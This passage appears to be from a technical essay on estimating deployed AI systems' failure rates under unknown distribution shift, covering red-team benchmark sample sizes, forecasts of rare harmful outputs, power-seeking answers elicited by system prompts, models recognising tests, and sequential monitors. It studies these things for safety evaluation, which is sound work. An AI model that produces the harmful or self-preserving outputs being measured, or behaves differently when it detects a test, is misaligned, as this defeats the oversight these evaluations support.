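Waymo also advises against comparing its cars with the national average. Instead, it weights human crash rates by where its cars drive, which is similar to importance weighting. The cities where they drive have almost no snow, so no weighting of these miles can provide evidence about winter roads. Waymo also changes its software, so miles driven with older versions count fully as evidence only if the newer versions are at least as safe.

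In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, a writer who worked on a reanalysis of the problem objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. The writer would combine the mileage with the confidence engineers had in the car's safety before it was driven. Even then, the writer finds that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

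### Kinds of case that the sample has missed

A sample can also be used to estimate how much of real use it misses. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 random requests into kinds and finds 1,200 kinds that appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next request will be of a kind not in the sample is about 1,200/10,000, or 12%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

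The reasoning assumes only that the requests are exchangeable. Adding the next request to the collection makes 10,001. That request is of a new kind exactly when it is a one-off, the only request of its kind in the enlarged collection. Under exchangeability, the last request is as likely as any other to be a one-off. The chance of a new kind therefore equals the expected share of one-offs among the 10,001, and the share among the first 10,000 is a close estimate of it.

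Suppose the company writes test cases for every kind it has found and improves the system until it fails on 1% of requests of those kinds. Those kinds account for 88% of future requests, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the system handles every new kind correctly, to 12.9%, if it handles none. The one-offs can narrow this range. If the system failed on 90 of the 1,200 before the company tuned it to handle them, the same reasoning implies that about 0.9% of future requests will both belong to a new kind and cause that earlier version to fail.

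The 12% figure depends on how finely the company divides requests. If every distinct wording counts as a separate kind, nearly all kinds are one-offs and the estimate approaches 100%. Repeated questions from the same customer can make the estimate too low, because a kind that only one person ever asks about no longer looks like a one-off. Most importantly, the estimate holds only while the distribution stays the same. A new handset can bring in a group of unfamiliar questions the next day, and the company can't predict them from the 1,200 one-offs.

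### Stress tests and the frequency of hard cases

Testers usually look for rare failures with a stress test made up of hard cases. A stress test doesn't give the live failure rate by itself, but a tester who knows how common the hard cases are in live use can estimate that rate with far less grading than random sampling needs. Suppose one message in 20,000 to the phone company comes from someone who can't reach the emergency services, and the chatbot mishandles 30 of 300 such messages written by a tester. The failure then occurs in about one message in 200,000, or 50 times a day if the company receives 10 million messages a day. With random sampling, the tester would have to grade about 600,000 messages to find three examples.

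How often the topic comes up is easier to measure than how often the answers fail, because the company can search its logs for the topic without grading any answers. But the 300 invented messages must be about as hard as the real ones, and customers in trouble may write less clearly than testers.

In other branches of engineering, a stress test can support a claim about normal use without data on how often each condition occurs. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will very probably hold the expected load, because greater weight puts greater strain on the same parts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, so a program may handle many difficult inputs and then fail on an ordinary one. They therefore regard stress testing of software as an aid to debugging more than a way to measure reliability.

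### How much a red-team result can prove

In red-team evaluations, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. Two widely used public prompt sets for these evaluations are AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and HarmBench, with 400. In a July 2026 paper, Kaur calculates which claims the results on such sets can support.

Many safety reports claim that a new model is safer than the last. Suppose the old model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%. A test with 400 prompts would detect this difference only 18.7% of the time, and a test with 520 prompts 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. By the same calculation, detecting a drop from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 would require about 371,000 prompts for each model.

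Kaur then asks how far a clean run should shift belief between two hypotheses, a harm rate of p and a rate of half that. The answer is the ratio of the chances of a clean run under each, which is

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, the ratio is 0.073. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 14 to 1. With p at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the odds are only 1.3 to 1, because even the riskier model would often pass all 520 prompts.

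| Harm rate p | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one harmful output | Clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards p/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur finds the top row encouraging, because existing benchmarks are large enough there, and the bottom row discouraging, because no affordable benchmark would be. Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this happens when p is above about 0.13%. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because once p exceeds about 0.27%, both results favour the safer model and the clean run only does so more strongly. One failure in 520 favours the safer model in that range because the riskier one would probably have failed more often.

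For the most serious harms, people often want to know whether a model can produce the harmful output at all. One reproduced example shows that it can, and Kaur accepts that a test run that produces no such output is almost no evidence that it can't.

Skilled attackers can extract more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts do at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of the safe models, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the 90% figure, a laboratory would have to run the campaign against a model that it knows to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report doing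 this. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as one trial, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

These calculations concern only the size of the test. To check whether the prompts resemble real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity in wording was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Similarity based on embeddings averaged 0.19 and 0.055, respectively.

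Kaur concludes that the benchmarks occupy a narrow and partly redundant region. By other measures in the paper, including MMD, the benchmarks are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from real queries (0.014 to 0.020), which is some evidence against calling them redundant.

It is unsurprising that lists of harmful requests differ from ordinary chat. Kaur warns that this comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, which are the inputs that matter for catastrophic misuse. A benchmark could be unlike everyday conversation but close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Settling this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

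### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In a clean run, every pass counts the same, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures too rare to appear in their tests. A language model's replies to the same query vary, so each query has a probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. For example, a model might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once.

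Jones and colleagues measure this probability for every query in an evaluation set and estimate how quickly the largest values grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for the riskiest queries the score of Q(n) rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

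The assumption means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. If Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, the base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast logarithms are then about −2.67 for n = 10,000 and −1.78 for n = 100,000.

| Queries | Level exceeded by one query in that number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
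| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

Small probabilities can also add up even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a chance of 1 in 100,000 of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

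| Average error, in powers of ten | Line through the ten highest | Bell curve through all |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Those misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

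In a smaller experiment that was closer to practical use, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that signals useful instructions. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment used system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) instead of queries. The researchers forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no prompt in the evaluation set had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

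The method depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the top of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which produces the line. They acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line applies.

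The assumption is also more plausible for the paper's queries than for a real service's traffic. One model following one instruction wrote all the queries about a substance, so they probably form a fairly smooth population. Real traffic mixes very different groups. If one user in 50,000 knows a trick that works 90% of the time, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries may contain no hint of it.

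The largest deployment in the tests was about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, and most were smaller. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 10 million would go ten times further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution, so they did not study shifts between them. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage, as in traffic replay, but warn that attackers adapt to the model. An attacker who finds a prompt that works 1.7% of the time can send it 100 times and have a better than 80% chance of at least one success.

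## Why the deployment distribution cannot be known from inside the system

A larger sample makes it easier to rule out rare failures. Other limits remain no matter how much data an operator collects, because the data lack the necessary information.

For a model, "inside the system" means its current input and what it learned in training. For an operator, it means the company's records: an old evaluation set with correct answers, a log of live inputs, and the system's outputs. These records usually lack correct answers for the live inputs, often lack a reliable account of what the model trained on, and never include future inputs.

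The model has much less information about the deployment distribution than the operator does. A question about returning a phone doesn't show how many other customers ask the same thing. Models can sometimes recognise a test, but identifying the source of one input doesn't reveal the proportions of different inputs in real use. If testers and customers are equally likely to send a particular message, reading it should not change the model's estimate of the odds that it is a test. The model also can't tell that a right answer has changed unless someone gives it the new one. If the phone company shortens its return period to 14 days, a chatbot that nobody has updated will still answer "30 days" with the same confidence. If the operator gives the model the company's logs, the model has the same information and limits as the operator.

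### Unlabelled inputs leave accuracy open

Suppose half of the live inputs are of a familiar type on which the system scored 95%, and half are of a type that the evaluation set lacks. If the familiar half hasn't changed, it contributes 47.5 points to overall accuracy. The new half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so overall accuracy lies between 47.5% and 97.5%. With a million more unlabelled inputs, we could estimate the new type's share of use more precisely, but the range would stay the same.

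An estimator that uses only the inputs, the system's outputs and the old answers receives the same data at both ends of this range, so it gives the same estimate. That estimate must be at least 25 points off at one end. With correct answers for 100 randomly chosen live inputs, the tester can estimate overall accuracy to within about 10 points with 95% confidence. If the tester trusts the 95% accuracy figure for the familiar half, correct answers for 100 inputs from the new half alone reduce that margin to about 5 points.

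Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the live accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the tester's assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for P(y | x), the frequencies of the right answers to each live input. This holds even if the tester knows the full distribution of old inputs with their answers and the full distribution of live inputs, which is more than any finite log could reveal.

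A tester who knows P(y | x) can calculate a classifier's accuracy. To prove the converse, suppose that a problem has two possible answers and that two versions of P(y | x) both fit everything the tester knows. Suppose also that, wherever the versions differ, a classifier gives the answer that is less likely under the first version than under the second. Its error rate is then higher under the first version, and the tester cannot calculate it because they cannot tell which version is true.

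The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers, so a tester with special knowledge of one system may do better. If engineers can show that the system refuses every input of the new type, and refusals count as failures, they can calculate its accuracy as 47.5% without labeling any data.

What the phone company can conclude from its complaints during the storm depends on which kind of shift it assumes. The share of complaints containing the words "no connection" rose from 12.5% before the storm to 30% during it. Under covariate shift, a complaint with those words still has a 24% chance of coming from a network fault. Under label shift, faults have become more common, and customers with a fault describe it in the same words as before. The company's log of complaints would be the same in both cases.

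| Rule the system follows | Accuracy before the storm | During it, under covariate shift | During it, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never report a fault | 95% | 91.2% | 60% |
| Report a fault for "no connection" | 88.5% | 75.6% | 78% |

The rule that is better under one assumption is worse under the other, so the company can't rank them without deciding what kind of shift it faces. From a similar example, Garg and colleagues conclude that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under both kinds of shift. They also claim that the two estimates differ for every classifier, always in the same direction for a given shift. The table contradicts this, since the covariate-shift figure is higher in the first row and lower in the second. This claim rests on a sign error near the end of their proof, but their main conclusion still holds because it requires only one classifier with two different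 estimates.

A system's accuracy can fall even when its inputs don't change. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which random errors corrupt the correct answers regardless of the input. If these errors flip a fifth of the answers to yes-or-no questions, a system that was right 95% of the time is now right 77% of the time (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%), but a two-sample test on the inputs would not detect the change.

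The same gap affects systems that return a list of plausible answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies lists that must include the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time for every category. If a new type of complaint might include network faults, the only safe policy without labels is to list "network fault" for most complaints of that type, which clutters the lists if none of them are faults. Labels remove the need for this, but they have to cover every category. With ten categories and 95% confidence in all of them at once, the paper's procedure needs at least 57 labelled live cases per category before it can safely leave any category off a list.

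A tester who already knows something about the shift may need far fewer labels. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, study how to build a classifier for new data, but their reasoning also applies to scoring one. Suppose the company knows that one of two clues, a complaint's wording or the menu the customer used, will look familiar in live complaints and still indicate the right answer, but doesn't know which one.

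If one of the two clues already fails on the old cases, the company can rule it out using those cases alone. If both clues work on the old cases but live complaints come through menus that didn't exist before, unlabelled inputs are enough to rule out the menu as a clue. If both clues look familiar in the live complaints but point to different answers, the company needs labels, though only a few. On yes-or-no questions, a clue that is right 95% of the time will be right in at least two of three disagreements 99% of the time.

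### What label-free estimators assume

Many methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs, but each relies on an assumption to make up for the missing labels. Importance weighting by input type assumes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answers to each input don't. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), performance estimators commonly assume that the right answers haven't changed.

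Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy on live inputs from a classifier's confidence in each answer. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 evaluation cases right. The tester finds the threshold that its confidence exceeds in exactly 900 of those cases, say 0.62. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on 780 of 1,000 live inputs, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

The estimate can be accurate even when some answers above the threshold are wrong, because right answers below it can cancel them out. On the evaluation set, there might be 40 of each. The estimate is accurate in deployment if the two numbers are still equal. If 150 live answers above the threshold are wrong and only 30 below it are right, true accuracy is 66%, and the estimate is 12 points too high.

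Label-shift correction instead estimates how common each answer has become. The phone company's second rule reports a fault for 60% of real faults and 10% of other complaints. If q is the share of live complaints that are real faults, the rule reports a fault for 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) of all live complaints. During the storm it reports a fault for 30% of them, so q is 40% and the rule's estimated accuracy is 78%. The calculation assumes that customers with each kind of problem write as they did before. If the change is covariate shift, only 8.8% of complaints are faults, and the correction overstates their share more than fourfold.

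The correction also needs a rule that separates the categories well. If the rule classified 60% of faults and 55% of other complaints as faults, a 1-point error in the measured share of complaints it classified as faults would change the estimate of q by 20 points.

A third method trains two models on the same data with different random choices and uses how often they disagree on live inputs to estimate the error rate. It assumes that disagreement is as common as error, which is false when the models make the same mistake. For example, after the return period changes, two models trained on the old rule will both answer "30 days", so the method will estimate an error rate of zero on these questions even though every answer is wrong.

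Garg and colleagues compared such estimators on image and text classifiers, using labels from the new data only to check the results. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. In Living-17, a set of animal photographs, a category's subtypes can differ between training and testing, as when a classifier trains on some breeds of dog and is tested on others.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement between models | Thresholded confidence |
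|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shifts | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, same subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the best of the three methods throughout, and an error of 0.8 points is small enough to be useful. But every method became much less accurate with new subtypes, and operators most need an estimate when inputs are unfamiliar. Garg and colleagues could recognise the failure only because they had the labels.

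Later work has mostly refined the assumptions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each category, because models tend to be overconfident and unequal category sizes make this worse. They report better estimates than earlier methods on several measures of performance. The adjustment can't detect when the correct answer for an input has changed, since confidence depends only on the model and the input.

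Another estimator, for radar detectors, uses label frequencies from the training data as its reference instead of the frequencies of the detector's own predictions. In the scenarios tested in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), its error did not clearly grow as the predictions shifted. A fixed reference makes sense if real targets are about as common in deployment as in training, but is harder to justify otherwise.

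*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on a pool of reference models and applies it to a new model and new unlabelled data. One difficulty it identifies is that the new model may behave unlike any in the pool. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, handle covariate shift together with selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. On intensive-care records, their estimates were more accurate than those from methods that handle only one problem. Their method assumes that the recorded features explain which outcomes are missing, which the records alone can't confirm.

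### Test cases the model may have trained on

An operator may have test cases with correct answers but not know whether the model has already learned those answers. The score on these cases is then reliable only if a few inputs make up nearly all use.

Talwar's proof compares two models that both answer every test case correctly. On all other inputs, one is always right and the other is always wrong. If the test inputs account for 40% of use, the models' true accuracies are 100% and 40%. An evaluator who sees only their answers to the test cases can't distinguish them, so any accuracy estimate is at least 30 percentage points off for one of them.

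If k test cases are enough to estimate accuracy to within e on average, some set of at most k inputs must account for at least 1 − 2e of use. For example, to get within 5 percentage points with 1,000 cases, a set of at most 1,000 inputs must make up at least 90% of use. Except in trivial cases, assumptions about the task or the measure of quality don't remove this requirement, because the argument depends only on how use is spread over inputs.

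When use is concentrated enough, an evaluator can record the model's answers on one sample and estimate from a second sample how often each input occurs. Any input that appears only in the second sample counts as a failure. A more elaborate version estimates from the data how concentrated use is, so its upper limit on the error rate is valid even if use is widely spread.

This works, but the required number of cases grows roughly in proportion to the number of common inputs, because a model might fail on exactly the inputs that the sample happens to undercount. With fresh cases, about 400 random ones are enough to measure accuracy to within 5 points, regardless of the number of common inputs.

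On Talwar's pessimistic reading, scores on old benchmarks can mislead, so evaluators have to find fresh random cases. He also offers an optimistic reading, that real use is often concentrated, in which case contamination isn't a concern. In a collection of Reddit text with 3.46 million distinct words, 1,000 words account for nearly three-quarters of all occurrences and 100,000 for nearly 99%, so Talwar suggests that a moderate number of words may be enough to evaluate a system that reads English aloud. He also cites a finding that more than 30% of the ChatGPT prompts in one study fell into one of 66 tasks.

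The evidence is weaker for chatbots than for words. Up to 70% of those prompts fell outside the 66 tasks, and each task covers many different inputs. Two requests to rewrite an email belong to the same task, but a model that has memorised one good rewrite may do badly on the other. The share of use that the most common inputs make up also depends on how quickly frequencies fall. If the i-th most common input has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the top 100 inputs make up 99% of use. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i^1.2, the top 100 make up only about 64%, and the top 10,000 about 86%.

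Some tasks have a structure that lets an evaluator work with fewer fresh answers. Suppose a model should double any number, but it has memorised that 2 gives 4 and triples every other number. An evaluator who tests only 2 will see the correct answer. If a model multiplies by a constant, though, its answer for 2 should equal its answer for 7 minus its answer for 5. Here the difference is 21 − 15 = 6, not 4, which exposes the fault. This method, which computer scientists call self-correction, still needs the known answer for 2, because a model that tripled every number would also be consistent. Talwar proves that the method works for several classes of mathematical functions, but nobody has a comparable rule for tasks such as giving advice about phone contracts.

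The impossibility proof also relies on an extreme model that is perfect on the test cases and useless elsewhere. Talwar calls this learner very adversarial and asks whether an evaluator could verify some reasonable restriction on how developers train models. The theorem therefore limits what a score on old cases can guarantee, but it doesn't imply that such scores are usually far off.

### Records of the past and the next month

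The arguments so far concern the present, but an operator usually wants to know about the future. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies the expectation that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't justify it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because any argument from past experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

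Suppose the phone company has measured its chatbot's accuracy for 36 months and found it near 80% every time. One hypothesis is that accuracy stays near 80% indefinitely. Another is that it stays there for 36 months and then falls to 50%. Both fit the company's records equally well, so the company can't use those records to choose between them. A fall in month 20 would have refuted the first hypothesis, but no number of steady months can prove that the next one will be steady.

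Estimating the chance of a sudden change also requires an assumption of stability, in this case that the rate of such changes stays the same. If the company has seen no sudden change in 36 months, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8% on the chance of one in a given month. This limit applies to the coming month only if that month is exchangeable with the past 36.

The no-free-lunch theorems give the problem a mathematical form. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 methods of predicting from earlier days. For any given method, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history, so every method is right every day in one history, wrong once in three histories,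 wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in one. If all histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error of one half.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that all methods are equally good. Treating all histories as equally likely assumes that learning is impossible, since even after 99 tasty breakfasts the chance of a hundredth would still be one half. The theorems do support the claim that no method can learn from data without some built-in assumption about which patterns to expect. A user can justify a standard method relative to a stated assumption. For example, if the phone company assumes that accuracy drifts by at most half a point a month, it can work out which average of past scores gives the best forecast. The company still has to defend the half-point limit, because the mathematics justifies only the choice of average.

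Hume's problem applies to all empirical science, so it gives no special reason to distrust an evaluation of a machine learning system. An engineer who trusts steel to behave tomorrow as it did in yesterday's tests can't prove that it will. But some assumptions of stability have better support than others. The engineer can rely on well-tested theories of why steel holds. The phone company knows of reasons to expect change, since it launches handsets and rewrites its rules, and the chatbot itself influences what customers ask. Much of that knowledge is in the company's plans rather than its logs.

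### Whether there is a distribution to know

In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that no true data-generating distribution exists in social settings. If they are right, a system deployed in such a setting has no true deployment distribution to discover. They accept such distributions as a useful simplification for stable devices such as roulette wheels. For people, they think probabilities describe a population someone has chosen, and different choices give different probabilities.

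The argument that the deployment distribution cannot be known from inside the system is strongest when the data describe people in detail. Suppose only three loan applicants in a given period have a particular combination of high income and other favourable details, and two of them default. Few would say that the true risk for such people is two-thirds, since one more applicant would change the figure to one-half or three-quarters. A longer period would include more such applicants, but circumstances may change during it.

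They also trained models to predict income from US census data for the four largest states, some on data from 2017 alone and others on data from 2014 to 2017. For carefully tuned models, around 10% of the predictions for 2018 differed by 10% or more depending on the training period, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The experiment therefore supports their doubts about a true probability for each individual more than it supports doubts about average error rates, which an evaluation set measures.

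Höltgen and Williamson start instead with a finite list of cases. Suppose the phone company receives 10,000 messages in June and the chatbot mishandles 800 of them. About 95% of all possible samples of 400 messages have an error rate between 5.4% and 10.6%. This follows from counting alone, without assuming a distribution that generates the messages. If the company picks its 400 at random, its estimate has about a 95% chance of falling in that range. Höltgen and Williamson prove a similar result for learning, where a developer uses the sample to choose among many models, and conclude that classical theory holds almost unchanged.

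A forecast lacks the random selection that is possible with a finite list. A tester can pick messages at random from June's list, but nobody randomly assigns messages to June or July. The counting result still implies that most ways of dividing the combined list would leave similar error rates in the two parts, but it can't establish that the division by date is one of them. *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, includes a similar distinction. A guarantee is a theorem that follows from assumptions, but some guarantees come from counting arguments and need no assumptions about how the data arose.

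Someone who prefers to speak of distributions would make the same point by saying that June's messages came from one distribution and July's from another, and that the company can't infer how the two are related from June's data without an assumption. Either way, the expected loss for a past month is close to a fact about that month's cases, while July's cases don't yet exist when the company wants its forecast. They may depend on decisions nobody has made, including whether to release the system.

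### What outside labels can settle

Correct answers from outside the system remove the first two limits, apart from sampling error. They might come from staff who look up the current rule, from a borrower's repayments or from a later diagnosis. They must be for randomly chosen live cases, and the model must not have trained on them. A language model that grades the system's answers counts as an outside source only if its mistakes are independent of the system's. If both learned the old return period, the grader will approve the system's wrong answer.

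Suppose a company checks its system's replies to 400 random customer messages from June and finds that 84% are correct. June's accuracy is then between about 80% and 88%, with 95% confidence and no assumption about covariate, label or concept shift. If the company also assumes that no more than 5% of use will change by July, either in the questions or in their right answers, July's accuracy should be between about 75% and 93%. No number of June labels can confirm the 5% assumption. Labels from July can test it, but only after customers have received July's answers.

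## Auditing, monitoring and guarantees when the distribution is unknown

A company that cannot know its deployment distribution in advance can still measure errors as they occur, raise an alarm when they increase, limit how much harm a shift can do and restrict where it uses the system. Each of these methods depends on an assumption, for example that the company picked the audited cases at random or that correct answers arrive in time.

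### Random audits with help from an automatic grader

A random audit, in which people label a random sample of live cases, is valid under any kind of shift if the labels are right and every live case had a known chance of selection, including conversations that customers abandoned or staff took over. The main drawback is the cost of labelling. For the company's 400 labelled replies from June, the 95% margin of error is ±3.6 percentage points, and halving it takes 1,600 labels in total.

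An automatic grader, such as a language model, can grade far more replies, but it makes mistakes of its own. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. They use the human labels to measure the grader's bias and then subtract it:

estimate = average automatic grade on unlabelled cases − average of (automatic grade − human grade) on labelled cases.

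Suppose people found 336 (84%) of the 400 June replies correct, and the grader passes 364 (91%). Its pass rate is therefore 7 points too high. The grader also passes 90% of 100,000 other June replies, so the combined estimate is 90% − 7 points = 83%.

The margin now depends mostly on how much the grader's errors vary, rather than on how much the replies vary. If the grader wrongly passed 32 of the 400 replies and wrongly failed four, the margin is 2.9 points, about what 630 human labels alone would give. A bad grader can widen the margin but doesn't bias the estimate.

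A refinement multiplies the automatic grades by a factor λ, which is smaller when the grader is less informative. With plenty of automatic grades and the best λ, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic grades. In the example, the correlation is 0.625 and the saving is 39%, so 400 human labels combined with automatic grades give about the same precision as 660 human labels alone.

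Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the same rule for comparing two systems, using the differences between their scores on each input. They tested it on six datasets of human-scored machine translations. When they relied only on GEMBA, a language-model grader, about 30% of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference. Adding human labels brought the share that did close to 95%, with narrower intervals than from human labels alone. Since the rule squares the correlation, even a grader that tends to prefer worse translations can save human labels if it does so consistently.

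Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the best available grader is no better than the system it grades, using it can save at most half of the human labels. They found smaller savings in practice. A developer of one of the strongest models therefore still needs at least 500 human labels for an evaluation that would otherwise take 1,000.

In a very small audit, the company can do more harm than good by estimating λ from the few labels it has. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores and n labels, the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 102. Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the margin also tends to make the margin too narrow. The company can avoid this by choosing λ on one half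 of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging. With 20 labels, this raises the required correlation to 0.35.

The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. A company that labels cases in June and applies the correction to July's automatic grades assumes that the grader's bias stayed the same. If the true share of good replies falls to 60% in July, while the grader still passes 98.8% of good replies and half of bad ones, as it did in June, it will pass 79.3% of all replies. Subtracting June's 7-point correction then gives an estimate of 72%, which is 12 points too high.

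*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses a small labelled set to estimate how often the grader passes good replies and how often it passes bad ones. If those two rates still hold in July, the share of good replies is (79.3 − 50)/(98.8 − 50), or 60%, which is correct. But the rates would also change if a kind of bad reply that the grader seldom catches appeared in July. Labelling a fresh random sample each month makes either correction safer.

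Audits also have to judge each case by the right standard. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service agent whose conversations are inspected around the clock. The inspectors judge each conversation by the policy in force at the time, so a later rule change doesn't make a previously correct answer count as a failure. They also separate the model's errors from faults in its tools or written instructions, which retraining wouldn't fix.

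A language model from outside the company does most of this inspection, so it could share blind spots with the agent. User satisfaction is a partial check, because customers may be satisfied with a refund that the policy didn't allow. Satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below the previous system to 1.7 points above it over five rounds of retraining.

### Alarms that remain valid under repeated checks

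An audit measures how a system did over a period, whereas monitoring helps people decide when to step in. If they run an ordinary significance test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. If nothing has changed and each month's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

The company could divide its allowance for false alarms among all future checks. With a total allowance of 10%, one standard scheme gives the tenth check 0.06% and each later check less. The tests become so strict that they miss real problems, partly because the scheme does not account for the similarity between successive results that share most of their data.

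Sequential tests avoid this by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose the company wants to know whether the chatbot's error rate has risen above 5%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets part of the money on each graded reply being wrong. A wrong reply doubles the money, and a correct one reduces it by about 5.3%. If the error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore check after every reply, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm if the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

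The alarm takes about 160 graded replies on average if the error rate rises to 10%, and about 35 if it rises to 20%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows more generally that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a monitor from tests of this kind. Before deployment, they use a labelled set to compute an upper limit on the error rate. As labelled live cases arrive, they update a lower limit on the live error rate that holds at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance the user chooses. The probability that it ever raises an alarm without a real increase of that size is at most δ, which the user also chooses.

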